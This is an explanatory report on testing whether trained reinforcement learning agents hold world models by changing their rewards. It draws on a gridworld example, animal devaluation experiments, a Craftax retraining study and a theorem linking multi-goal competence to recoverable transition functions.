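# Testing trained reinforcement learning agents for internal world models by changing their rewards

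## What it means for a trained agent to have a world model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a board game or a simulated robot's surroundings, and receives a number as its reward after each action. Over many attempts, it learns to act in ways that make the total reward as large as possible. A world model here means information inside the agent about what its actions lead to. The idea is older than reinforcement learning. In 1943, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that living things carry "working models" of their surroundings and try out actions on them first (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, 2026).

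Engineers build a world model into some agents. For others, researchers have to find out by experiment whether training produced one. One such experiment changes the reward but leaves the environment alone. An agent that has learned only a routine for collecting the old reward should do badly under the new one, while an agent that has learned how the environment works has what it needs to do well.

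### A floor of nine cells

A small example carries most of the ideas. A robot moves about on this floor:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | start | | |
| B | | ice | |
| C | | | reward |

The state is the cell the robot is in, and the actions are north, south, east and west. A move into the outer wall leaves the robot where it was. On the ice in B2, a move succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise the wheels spin and the robot stays in B2. Every other move works as intended. These facts make up the transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ given the present state s and the action a. For this floor it consists of 9 × 4 × 9 = 324 numbers, nearly all of them 0 or 1. One exception is P(B3 | B2, east) = 0.8.

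Separately, the robot receives a reward of 1 when it enters C3, which ends the attempt, and 0 for every other move. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed and, if the policy also takes a goal as input, on that goal. A discount makes later rewards worth less, and here each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. The value of a state is the discounted reward the robot can expect from there on. Under the best policy, B3 has value 1, A3 has 0.9, A2 has 0.81 and the start, A1, has 0.729.

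The ice slows the robot a little. The value of B2 satisfies V = 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × V), which gives 0.878, slightly less than the 0.9 of A3, so the best route from the start goes round the edge. That would be an optimal route whatever the chance of slipping, because it is no longer than the route across the ice. A robot starting at A1 can therefore act optimally for this reward without any information about how slippery the ice is.

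### Training with a model and without one

A model-based method gives the robot a dedicated place to store the transition function. The robot counts where each move took it. If 50 attempts to go east from B2 ended 41 times in B3 and 9 times in B2, it estimates the chance of success at 0.82. It calculates values from such estimates before it moves. When someone shifts the reward to C1, the counts remain valid and the robot only has to recalculate the values. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out that the designers of such systems decide where the model is stored and how the system learns it, so there is "no mystery involved".

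A model-free method does not keep these counts. In Q-learning, a standard example, the robot stores one number, Q(s, a), for each pair of cell and action. This is its running estimate of the discounted reward to come. After each move, it shifts that number part of the way towards the reward it has just received plus 0.9 times the highest number stored for the cell it reached. Suppose Q(A3, south) is 0 and the highest number for B3 is Q(B3, south), which is 1. The robot steps south from A3 to B3, receives no reward, and with a step size of one half raises Q(A3, south) to 0.45. It then discards the fact that south led to B3. After enough practice, the 36 numbers are right and the robot can choose the action with the highest number for its current cell, even though the table does not record where any move leads.

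The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks saw the lack of a stored model as a strength. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) argued that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and leaves out no detail, so a robot should sense it well and often. His examples included two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, each with four one-bit proximity sensors and a control program that fitted on a single chip of 256 logic gates. They wandered about, chased moving objects and stopped before hitting them. The chasing emerged from simple behaviours running in parallel.

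The cars are good evidence that behaviour can look purposeful without a model, but weaker evidence about agents that must serve many purposes, because the cars as Brooks describes them have no input through which anyone could set a new goal. Sensing also gives an agent only the present state. A robot in B1 can sense that it is in B1, but not whether the ice is worth crossing. It could step on and find out, which is in the spirit of Brooks's advice and is a sound policy when mistakes do little harm.

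Why, then, might a model-free agent end up with a model? Deep reinforcement learning puts a neural network in place of the table. A table keeps every entry apart from the rest, whereas a network computes all its outputs from shared weights. If training demands good values for many goals, the one thing that stays the same from goal to goal is where the moves lead. The Bellman equation, which ties the value of an action to the values of the states that may follow it, makes the connection exact:

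Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + 0.9 × V(s′)]

The sum runs over all next states s′, and R is the reward for the move. The equation is normally used to calculate values from transition probabilities, but an observer who knows the values can also solve it for the probabilities. For example, suppose the observer knows that moving east from B2 leads either to B3, with unknown probability p, or back to B2. With the reward in C3, the stored values are Q(B2, east) = 0.878, V(B3) = 1 and V(B2) = 0.878. Then 0.878 = 0.9 × (p + 0.878 × (1 − p)), so p = 0.8. An observer who cannot rule out any of the nine cells as a destination faces eight unknowns, since the nine probabilities must sum to one. Each goal supplies one equation, so eight goals are enough if their equations are independent.

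Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) did this with trained networks in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*. They studied goal-conditioned agents, which receive the goal as an input, so that one can change it without retraining. They report that the values of such agents implicitly encode a unique and accurate world model, and they devised a procedure called P-learning to extract it. They then trained new policies entirely inside the model extracted from an agent for Reacher, a simulated arm. That agent had trained only on position goals, yet the new policies were close to optimal on velocity goals. This result concerns what the agent's values contain and doesn't establish whether the agent uses that content when it acts. The backwards calculation can also be sensitive to small errors. On the nine-cell floor, an error of 0.01 in Q(B2, east) alone shifts the answer for p by about 0.09.

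### What people mean by "world model"

Researchers use the term "world model" in different ways. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), finds that the term has a narrow meaning in model-based reinforcement learning, where it refers to a learned transition function together with a reward predictor. In the wider literature, the survey finds it applied to general-purpose simulators that support reasoning about causes and about what would have happened otherwise. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* also reports no consensus, and distinguishes people who want a model to understand the present situation from those who want one to predict the next. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives the broadest definition, which includes any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics in a way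 that supports understanding, prediction or decisions.

A definition that wide is no use for testing, because it is hard to think of a successful agent that doesn't meet it. Even the robot that circles the ice has captured something of the floor's structure. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model more narrowly, as an approximation to the transition function whose error stays within a stated bound. The paper distinguishes this from work that uses the phrase to mean a representation of the present state alone. For example, a network may represent the fact that the robot is in B2 but contain no information about what happens when it goes east.

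In the rest of this report, a world model is information in an agent from which someone could recover the transition function or an approximation to it. This definition excludes the reward predictor that is part of the survey's narrow meaning, because the experiment deliberately changes the reward.

### Information, representation and use

Even on this definition, people who say that an agent "has a world model" may mean any of three things. The first is that an outsider with enough computing time could calculate the transition function from the agent's policy. The second is that the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, encode the transition function. The third is that the agent uses this encoding to predict the results of actions and plans accordingly. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) makes a related distinction between explicit models, which simulate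 the environment step by step, and implicit ones, which hold knowledge in learned representations without running a simulator.

An agent can hold far more information about its environment than it uses. Suppose the robot is offered bets, each of which names a cell, an action, a target cell and a sum x between 0 and 1. Starting in the named cell, the robot can take the named action and receive 1 if it lands on the target, or take any other action and receive x for certain. The attempt then ends. The best choice is to gamble whenever the chance of landing on the target exceeds x. Offered the bet on going east from B2 to B3, a robot that always chooses best will gamble at every x up to 0.75 and take the certain reward at every x from 0.85 upwards, so an observer can conclude that the chance lies between 0.75 and 0.85. If x goes up in steps of 0.05, there are 324 × 21 = 6,804 possible bets, and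 the robot's choices in all of them determine the entire transition function to within about 0.05.

Suppose the 6,804 answers are stored in a table that controls the robot. The robot reads the bet, finds the matching row and acts. The table contains enough information for an outsider to reconstruct the floor's transition function, but nothing in the robot predicts anything. If the robot is given the goal of getting from B1 to B3, it has no row to look up, although the outsider could use the reconstructed function to plan that trip at once. Whether the table *represents* the 0.8 is debatable, because no entry contains that number and it appears only as the point where the answers switch.

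A real network is not a lookup table, and as environments grow, there are soon far too many separate answers to store. It is reasonable to guess that a network that handles thousands of such bets has learned something more compact, but this is a guess about how networks learn, and the answers alone do not establish it. Richens and colleagues likewise show that the policy of an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals determines the transition function, but they add that their theorem does not show that the agent uses this function to plan.

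Someone who has to predict how an agent will behave under an unfamiliar goal cares most about whether it uses a world model. An agent that plans with a good model may be competent at things nobody trained it to do, whereas the bet-taking table can't handle anything outside its list. Someone who wants to check an agent's plans for safety may only need the agent's policy to contain information about the environment's dynamics. Richens and colleagues note that several safety proposals depend on an accurate predictive model of the agent and its environment, and that model-free agents may become capable in settings that people cannot yet model. If a capable agent's policy contains the dynamics, people could extract them from the agent.

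The theorem is about the environment's real dynamics, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to foresee the agent's mistakes. Suppose the robot wrongly puts its chance of getting off the ice at 0.5. It will then switch from gambling to the sure payment at 0.5. An observer who assumes the robot is competent will draw a false conclusion about the floor, but one who assumes it acts consistently with its beliefs will correctly infer what it believes. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers the agent's own picture of the world if one assumes instead that the agent acts nearly as well as possible given its beliefs.

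### Two kinds of test

One kind of test examines the network's activations. The experimenter records them while the agent acts and trains a probe, a small model that predicts one chosen quantity from them. If the probe succeeds on fresh recordings, the activations contain information about that quantity. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports decoding the agent's position up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future from model-free agents with a memory. Results about future positions need careful interpretation, because those positions depend on the agent's habits as well as on the environment. If a robot in A2 always goes round the edge, it will be in B3 two moves later, and a probe can learn to predict this from the robot's current cell alone. A successful probe also doesn't show that the agent uses the information, so researchers often then alter the activations and check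 whether the agent's choices change to match.

The other kind of test needs only the agent's behaviour. In a reward-swapping test, the floor stays the same and the reward moves. If the robot starts in B1 and the reward is now in B3, crossing the ice is worth 0.878 and going round is worth 0.729, so a competent robot crosses. A robot that goes round has a regret of 0.149, where regret is the amount by which an agent falls short of the best possible performance on the same task. If the robot chooses optimally, its crossing shows that a move off the ice succeeds more than about 30 per cent of the time, which an observer could not have learned from any run from A1 to C3 round the edge. The test is cleanest with a goal-conditioned agent, because experimenters can watch its first attempt at the new goal. An agent without a goal input has to train again, and its later success may be due entirely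 to the new training. Experimenters can also run a transition-change control, in which the reward stays in B3 and the floor changes. If moves off the ice now succeed only one time in ten, the robot ought to go round. A robot that still crosses on its first attempt is acting on what it learned about the old floor. One that goes round at once, without having touched the new ice, must have another source of information, perhaps a sensor that registers how slippery the cell looks.

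## The case for testing by changing the reward

An agent that has memorized good actions and an agent that has learned how its world works can make the same moves until the reward changes. Suppose the robot in the nine-cell world has learned to reach C3, and the experimenter moves the reward to C1. If the robot has only a table of good actions for reaching C3, it will still go east from C2, away from the reward. If it knows the transition function, it can choose the right move toward C1 from every cell.

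The experimenter can easily rule out luck by starting the robot in each of the eight other cells and looking only at its first move. Six of those cells have a single best move towards C1, while A3 and B2 have two each. A robot choosing among the four directions at random would get all eight right about once in 16,384 tries.

An agent without a world model may still do well after the reward changes, either because an old habit happens to suit the new reward or because the agent learns so quickly that it seems to have needed no new learning. Both explanations are more serious alternatives to a world model than chance is. Psychologists faced both problems in animal experiments long before anyone trained a neural network to act, and their experimental designs can be used on trained agents almost unchanged.

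### Latent learning in the maze

In the 1890s Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that opened when the cat pressed a lever or pulled a string, and found that they escaped faster with practice. He concluded that a satisfying result strengthens the link between a situation and a response, and that the animal learns nothing about the result itself. In reinforcement learning terms, he was describing a model-free learner. Blaisdell (2008), in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, describes this "Law of Effect" and the experimental evidence against it.

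Edward Tolman thought that animals learn what to expect. In the best-known experiment on this idea, Tolman and Honzik (1930) put hungry rats into a maze of 14 T-shaped units, where only one sequence of turns led from the start box to the goal box. They counted an error whenever a rat entered a dead end. One group found food in the goal box every day, another never did, and a third found food only from day 11 onwards.

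On day 12, after a single meal in the maze, the third group's errors dropped sharply. A textbook chart of the results, Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, even seems to show these rats making fewer errors from then on than the rats that had found food from the start. The rats that never found food improved only a little over the 17 days. Ormrod (2008) gives the usual conclusion that the learning took place without showing in behaviour, which is why it is called latent.

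The speed of the change counts against the simplest model-free learner, but not against all model-free learners. Suppose a rat learned one step at a time, as the Q-learning robot does, and had all its values at zero on day 10. The meal on day 11 would raise the value of only the last correct turn. The turn before it would gain value on day 12, and the first of the 14 turns would not gain value until the fourteenth rewarded trip, on day 24, after the experiment had ended. Some other model-free methods credit every recent action at once when a reward arrives, so one meal could change the whole route, although they would also credit that day's wrong turns.

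It is also doubtful that the rats went unrewarded for the first ten days. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, a review of 48 introductory psychology textbooks, lists among their errors the claim that these experiments prove unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement. The experimenters lifted each rat out of the maze when it reached the goal box, which the rat may well have found rewarding. If so, the rats could have had a weak preference for the correct turns by day 10, and the food may only have made them more motivated to act on it. In terms of the nine-cell floor, the experiment made the reward larger but kept it in the same place.

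Tolman's larger claim, that rats hold a map from which they can work out shortcuts, has held up less well. In his sunburst maze, 56 rats learned a winding route to food and then had to find another way when the experimenters blocked it. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis from 2026, finds that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence of shortcutting. This doesn't affect the latent-learning result, but it is a reason not to treat the "cognitive map" as settled by one experiment.

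### Spoiling the reward

Blaisdell points out another drawback of adding food to a maze. The new food can itself train a new habit, so a later improvement might not come from anything the animal knew before. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson avoided this problem by changing how much the animal valued the reward at a time when the animal could not act to get it.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, taught hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food. They also gave the rats a second food that did not depend on pressing, on separate days in one experiment and in strict alternation with the first food within each session in the other. They then gave the experimental group an aversion to the food earned by pressing, and the control group an aversion to the free food. Finally, they returned the lever to the rats but delivered no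 food. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the food they had earned pressed less than the control group.

Each part of the design rules out another explanation. The rats acquired the aversion away from the lever, so they could not have learned then that pressing led to something unpleasant. The lever produced nothing during the test, so they could not learn its new value from the food at that stage either. The control rats also had an aversion, which a later test confirmed was about as strong, so general wariness cannot explain the difference. The remaining explanation is that the rats had stored which food the lever produced and pressed less because they no longer wanted it. This knowledge is a very small piece of a transition function, covering one action and its result, but the evidence for it is good.

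Blaisdell describes an experiment in which Colwill and Rescorla (1985) trained each rat to press a lever for one reward and pull a chain for another, for example sugar solution for the lever and food pellets for the chain. The experimenters then paired one reward with a mild toxin. The rats cut back on the action that had earned that reward but kept up the other. A general loss of appetite doesn't explain this result, because it would have reduced both actions.

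Experimenters can also raise the value of an outcome. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe experiments in which thirsty animals pressed a lever for either water or a sodium solution. Later the experimenters deprived both groups of salt and gave them a lever that produced nothing. The animals that had earned the sodium solution pressed harder than those that had earned water. Salt hadn't mattered to them during training, when any liquid would do, yet they had learned which action led to it. This is perhaps the most interesting animal result for anyone testing an artificial agent, because the animals used knowledge that had been useless for the reward they trained on.

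Dolan and Dayan call an action goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of what it leads to and the animal wants that result at the time. An animal acting out of habit does so regardless of how much it currently values the result. They connect this distinction to the one between model-based and model-free reinforcement learning, which they treat as two ends of a spectrum rather than separate categories.

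With more training, an animal's behaviour can become less sensitive to the value of its reward. *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) describes a follow-up by Adams in which some rats had earned food with 100 presses and others with 500. Spoiling the food reduced pressing in the first group but not in the second. The extra 400 presses probably stopped the rats' knowledge of what the lever did from controlling their behaviour, rather than removing that knowledge.

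Training that offers a choice seems to protect against this. Klossek and colleagues gave 42 children aged three and four a touch screen on which two icons played clips from different cartoons. Half the children saw both icons on every trial and half saw one at a time, and both groups watched about ten clips of each cartoon. The experimenters then played three clips from one cartoon five times, to make the children tired of it, and disconnected the icons. The children who had trained with both icons now preferred the icon for the other cartoon, but those who had trained with one icon at a time showed no such preference.

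Testing an artificial agent at only one point in training may miss knowledge that an earlier test would have revealed, so it is worth testing saved copies from several stages. An agent trained on only one reward is also a poor candidate for the test, since nothing in its training required it to tell outcomes apart.

### Three forms of the test for a trained agent

Unlike a psychologist studying a rat, an experimenter can stop an artificial agent from learning by freezing its network's weights. The agent can still act and, if it has a memory, remember what has happened in the current episode. The test then takes one of three forms, depending on how the agent finds out about the new reward.

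| Form | How the new reward reaches the agent | Weights | What the experimenter measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal as input | The experimenter enters it | Frozen | Regret on the first attempt |
| Unannounced change | The agent meets it while acting | Frozen | Regret once the agent has met it |
| Retraining | Training adjusts the weights | Changing | Practice needed to reach a set score |

The form of the test closest to devaluation gives the agent its goal as an input, which requires a goal-conditioned agent. The experimenter enters a target cell that the robot has never had as a goal, and any competence it shows on the first attempt must already have been in its weights. This form also gives a separate result for every pair of starting cell and goal, so the experimenter can see whether the robot is weak in one corner of the floor.

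Failure is harder to interpret. The robot may have no model of where its moves lead, or it may have one and not use it, which happens in neural networks too. It may also have misinterpreted an input it had never seen before. Starting the robot next to the new goal helps check for this. If a robot in C2 goes west whenever the goal is C1, it has probably interpreted the input correctly, so failures from further away need another explanation. The goal input also limits which goals can be tested. A robot that takes a single cell as its goal can't be told to reach C3 while staying off the ice.

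In an unannounced change, the reward moves in the middle of an episode without the agent being told. The robot arrives at C3, receives nothing and has to look elsewhere. Even a perfect model of the floor wouldn't help it guess where the reward has gone, so comparing it with a robot that knows would be unfair. The fair part of the test begins after the robot has found the reward in its new place once. Suppose it found the reward when it entered C1 from B1, and the experimenter then puts it down in B3. If it heads straight for C1 by way of C3 and C2, it has combined one new fact about the reward with older knowledge of the floor. Tolman and Honzik's design had the same structure, with the meal on day 11 and the test on day 12, except that here the reward actually moves.

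An agent can fail this form of the test because it has not registered the change in value, as rats sometimes do. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar solution. They made half the rats ill immediately after the sugar session and the other half six hours later, too late for the illness to put them off the sugar. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats made ill immediately did less of the second action but just as much of the first. In another experiment, letting rats taste the sugar again after the illness reduced the first action as well. Other experimenters had found that rats cut back without tasting the food again, and Balleine and colleagues suggest that whether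 rats need to taste it again depends on how close an action is to the reward. Experimenters testing an artificial agent should therefore record whether it has encountered the changed reward before they attribute its failure to ignorance of the environment.

The standard example of this form in a neural network comes from *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018). Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues used a model-free algorithm to train a recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next in its activity. The network's inputs included its own last action and last reward. After training, the researchers froze the weights and gave the network the two-step task, which psychologists had devised to separate model-based from model-free choice in people.

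In the task, the agent first chooses between two actions. Suppose action A leads to state X 80 per cent of the time and to state Y otherwise, while action B does the reverse. One state gives rewards often and the other rarely, and from time to time they swap. Now the agent chooses A, lands in Y and receives a reward. A learner that only strengthens rewarded actions will choose A again, but one that knows the transition probabilities will infer that Y is probably the good state and choose B, which leads there more often. If Y gives a reward 90 per cent of the time and X 10 per cent, the probability of a reward is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for B and only 0.26 for A. Wang and colleagues found the pattern of choices expected from a learner that knows the transition probabilities.

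Their result showed that model-free training can produce a network whose behaviour looks model-based, even though its weights stay fixed during the test. It is weaker evidence that the network contains a model it could use for anything else. The network was trained on a great many episodes with the same structure, and a rule with four cases is enough to produce the pattern: after a likely transition, repeat the action if it was rewarded and switch if it wasn't, and after an unlikely transition, do the opposite. A reward change of a kind the network was trained on is a much easier test than a new kind of change.

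In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, an AI safety proposal, Hubinger (2019) suggests training an agent that sees its previous reward as part of each observation, then changing the displayed number at test time. If the agent keeps pursuing the original reward, training has presumably stored the goal in its weights. If it pursues the displayed reward, it has learned to take its goal from its environment. Hubinger also suggests two comparison agents, one that never sees a reward and one that sees the reward each available action would bring next.

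The proposal is about where an agent's goal comes from, and only indirectly about what the agent knows. But it points to an ambiguity in the behavior of any frozen agent without a goal input. A robot that keeps returning to C3 after the reward is gone may know the floor well and still be pursuing its old goal. The agent that sees the next reward for every action raises the opposite problem. Where rewards are frequent, it can do well by always picking the action with the highest displayed reward, without knowing where any move leads. This would not help it much on the nine-cell floor, because every displayed reward is zero until the robot is next to the goal.

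**Retraining.** Many agents have no goal input and no memory that would let them notice a change, so the experimenter can only train them further on the new reward and count how much practice they need. This count always depends on the learning algorithm as well as the agent. Suppose the robot's table gives the move from C2 to C3 a value of 1, and the reward is then removed from C3, though the attempt still ends there. With a step size of one half, the value falls below 0.1 after four visits. With a step size of one tenth, it takes 22 visits, even though the robot started with the same table.

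Exploration matters as much. A robot that almost always takes the move it rates highest may take a long time to reach C1, while one that moves randomly one time in five will find it sooner. Neither difference has anything to do with a world model. A network can also carry over useful skills other than knowledge of transitions. If the robot sees the floor through a camera, its first round of training will have taught it to tell one cell from another, and that alone should speed up the second round. Fast adaptation therefore shows that the network kept something useful from earlier training, but further evidence is needed to show that this was a model of the environment.

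### Controls

Before the test, the experimenter should run the agent's old policy on the new reward. Two best routes lead from A1 to C3, one along the top and down the right-hand side, the other down the left-hand side and along the bottom. The second route passes through C1, so if the reward moves there, a robot that has learned this route will collect it in the fewest possible moves just by following its old policy. The experimenter should therefore choose starting cells and rewards for which the old policy does badly.

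The new rewards should be ones the agent didn't train on, and the test is harder if they differ in kind from the training rewards. A robot that has trained on every target cell except C2 may reach C2 by blending what it does for C1 and C3. Having it visit two cells in a given order is a harder test, but only works if the goal input can express that task. If it can't, the experimenter can at least exclude a whole region of the floor from the training goals while still letting the robot move through it.

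Held-out rewards also need to be as difficult as the ones they are compared with. Starting from A1, a robot that moves at random reaches A2 on its first move one time in four, but it reaches C3 in the minimum of four moves only about one time in 50. If most of the training goals are near the start and most of the held-out goals are far away, a drop in score may reflect only distance. It helps to match the two sets of goals by distance, by how often the best route crosses the ice, and by how often the robot visited the area in training.

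In the retraining form, comparison with an agent trained from scratch on the new reward shows how much the earlier training saved, provided that both agents use the same algorithm, settings and amount of exploration. Latent-learning experiments make the same comparison between animals that have already explored the maze and animals new to it. In the two forms with frozen weights, training a new agent on the new reward until it stops improving gives an estimate of the best possible score, which is needed to calculate regret in an environment too large to solve exactly. The tests should also include the transition-change control, which can expose a routine that works whatever the floor is like.

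### Changing the goals of an agent in Craftax

A preliminary experiment in Craftax shows how hard it is to run the test on an agent not designed for it. Craftax is a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, in which the player has to survive, fight monsters, gather materials and make tools. The agent was a transformer with about five million weights and a memory of past observations, trained for a billion steps with a model-free algorithm. It earned rewards for a long series of achievements and had no goal input.

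The researcher first looked for a goal inside the network that could be changed by hand. Probes trained on the activations predicted well what the agent would achieve next, which item it would gather or craft and which square it would interact with. But probes trained on only the raw observation did just as well, since a player's surroundings and inventory usually make the next sensible step obvious. Altering the activations using what the probes had learned also failed to make the agent pursue other goals.

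Retraining the agent on new rewards worked better. The researcher trained copies of it for a further 50 million steps, one twentieth of the original training, each on one of 12 new rewards. One copy was rewarded only for killing cows, another only for making torches, and another only for placing stone on lava. A penalty discouraged large changes to the weights. The researcher then copied only the most heavily changed weights into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the five million weights was enough for the original to do as well as the retrained copy, averaged over 1,000 episodes. Agents given the weights for two rewards at once mostly pursued both.

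If changing at most one per cent of the weights redirects the agent, the other 99 per cent must hold most of what it needs to hunt, mine and build. They could hold it as a world model with a small, replaceable goal attached, or as a collection of separate routines, one of which the retraining strengthens. The researcher leaned towards the second reading, describing what the agent had as goal-specific reflexes, and found no sign of long-range reasoning that could be directed at an arbitrary goal, though the evidence from the weights was inconclusive. The weights for hunting zombies overlapped considerably with those for hunting skeletons, which fits either reading because both tasks require the same skills.

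The choice of rewards makes it hard to decide between them. Ten of the 12 were for things that the original training had already rewarded the first time the agent did them in an episode. The other two were for placing stone on water or lava, which helps the agent move around. The agent was therefore retraining on parts of its original task. A more revealing test would reward a combination of familiar actions that had never been rewarded, such as building a crafting table at the water's edge. The researcher would then need to train a fresh agent on the same reward and compare how many training steps each agent needed to learn it.

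## Why competence at many goals fixes a model of the environment

The Craftax experiment could not show whether the agent held a model of the game or a collection of separate routines. Richens and colleagues instead proved mathematically that if any agent does well at a wide enough range of goals, its choices determine the environment's transition function to within a stated error.

The theorem covers the case in which an observer knows an agent's goals and policy and works out the model. Two related problems are planning, which derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which derives the goal from a model and a policy. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer can fully determine the reward only by seeing the best policy in several environments, whereas working out the model requires seeing the agent's choices for several goals in one environment.

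### Environments, goals and failure rates

The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and at least two actions. The transition probabilities must stay the same over time, the agent must see which state it is in, and every state must be reachable from every other. The nine-cell floor meets these conditions if reaching C3 no longer ends the attempt.

In this setting, the agent is given goals instead of rewards. A simple goal specifies some states or actions and whether they must occur now, at the next step, or at any time in the future. An experimenter can combine simple goals into a sequence that the agent has to achieve in order. The number of sub-goals in the sequence is its depth, n. The experimenter can also join several sequences with "or", so that the agent succeeds by completing any one of them. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must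 either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, the robot has to judge which option is more likely to work, and its choice reveals something about the probabilities.

An agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible chance is 0.65 and δ is 0.1, the agent's chance must be at least 0.585. So δ limits the agent's regret as a proportion of the best possible chance. The theorem also requires the agent to be deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action given the same history and goal, but the agent can have any architecture and be trained in any way.

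### Finding where the choice flips

Suppose the ice in B2 gets worse, so that a move east now reaches B3 with probability 0.3. An observer who doesn't know this number can find it by giving the robot a series of two-part goals. Each goal requires the robot to try the move east from B2 ten times, with no time limit for getting back to B2 between tries. The robot starts in A1, and its first action determines which of two conditions it must meet. If it first goes east, the move from B2 must succeed at most k times in the ten tries, and if it first goes west, more than k times.

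The robot has no influence over how often the ice lets it through, so it can only pick the likelier condition. The number of successes follows the binomial distribution, which gives these chances:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | west |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | west |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | west |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | east |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | east |

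An optimal robot therefore flips from west to east at k = 3. Dividing 3 by the ten tries gives an estimated probability of 0.3, though the published pseudocode subtracts a half first, which gives 0.25. Any probability between about 0.26 and 0.355 would produce a flip at the same k, so ten tries cannot narrow the estimate further.

The robot doesn't have to be optimal for this to work. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 could go east at k = 2 only if 0.38 were at least nine tenths of 0.62, which it is not. The flip in this example can't move unless the failure rate is at least 0.38.

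The earlier example of the bet-taking robot located a probability in much the same way, by offering the robot guaranteed payments of different sizes. These goals need no payments, because repeating the same move produces the range of odds. The observer can repeat the procedure for all 324 entries in the floor's transition function. With ten tries and a binary search, each entry takes at most four questions, for a total of about 1,300. The theorem as stated assumes the agent is competent at every goal up to the given depth, but the proof requires competence only at the goals the observer asks about.

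### How accurate the model must be

For any transition, let P be the true probability and P̂ the observer's estimate. Theorem 1 states that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The n in this formula is the depth of the goals. Ten tries give a depth of 21, because the first action is one sub-goal and each try adds two more (going east from B2, then getting the required outcome). For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.22 at depth 11 (five tries) and about 0.07 at depth 101 (50 tries). Halving the error takes roughly four times the depth.

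Estimates from good agents are often more accurate than the bound guarantees. Richens and colleagues show that when δ is small and n is large, the error scales as δ/√n plus a term in 1/n. In the ice example, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 and 100 tries has to flip at exactly k = 30, though the general bound allows an error of about 0.05.

The formula also gives an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 the same bound of 0.07 at depth 901. So even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success must contain an accurate model, provided it maintains that tenth on very deep goals. This is hard, because an agent that loses 1 per cent of its chance of success at every sub-goal has lost 90 per cent of it after about 230 of them. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for deterministic agents that choose only by their present state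 and goal. If such an agent is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal deep enough to push it past that rate. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which concerns goals up to a fixed depth, but it means that testing an imperfect agent of this kind on ever deeper goals cannot make the bound arbitrarily tight.

The bound is also weak for rare events. For P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and depth 101, it is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent can treat such an event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem's conditions. Richens and colleagues conclude that imperfect agents need only a sparse model covering the more common transitions. This is a limitation for anyone who wants to extract a model to check for accidents, since serious accidents are often rare.

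At the other extreme, the bound is zero when P is exactly 0 or 1, as P is for nearly every entry on the nine-cell floor. An agent with a failure rate below 1 never chooses a condition that cannot be met, so it never bets on an impossible move. But the observer doesn't know in advance which moves are impossible, and with ten tries an optimal robot makes the same choices for an impossible move as for one that succeeds 6 per cent of the time.

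### An experiment with agents that break the rules

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. Each agent learned from its own random walk of 500 to 10,000 steps, and the researchers trained ten agents at each walk length. The environment has 100 state-action pairs, so a 500-step walk samples each pair only about five times on average.

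The researchers used a simpler kind of two-part goal, in which the agent chooses whether to aim for a run of successes or a run of failures. If P is again 0.3, the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.028, the chance of two successes in a row is 0.09, and the chance of three is 0.027. An optimal agent will therefore choose two successes over ten failures, but ten failures over three successes. From these two choices, an observer can work out that P lies between about 0.245 and 0.302.

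The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities for some of the depths and walk lengths:

| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

At every depth and for every length of training, the agents failed some goals completely. Their worst-case failure rate was therefore 1, so Theorem 1 guarantees nothing about them. The extraction still worked well on average. As agents learned to handle deeper goals with an average regret of no more than 0.04, the error in the recovered model fell at about the rate the theorem predicts for agents that meet its conditions.

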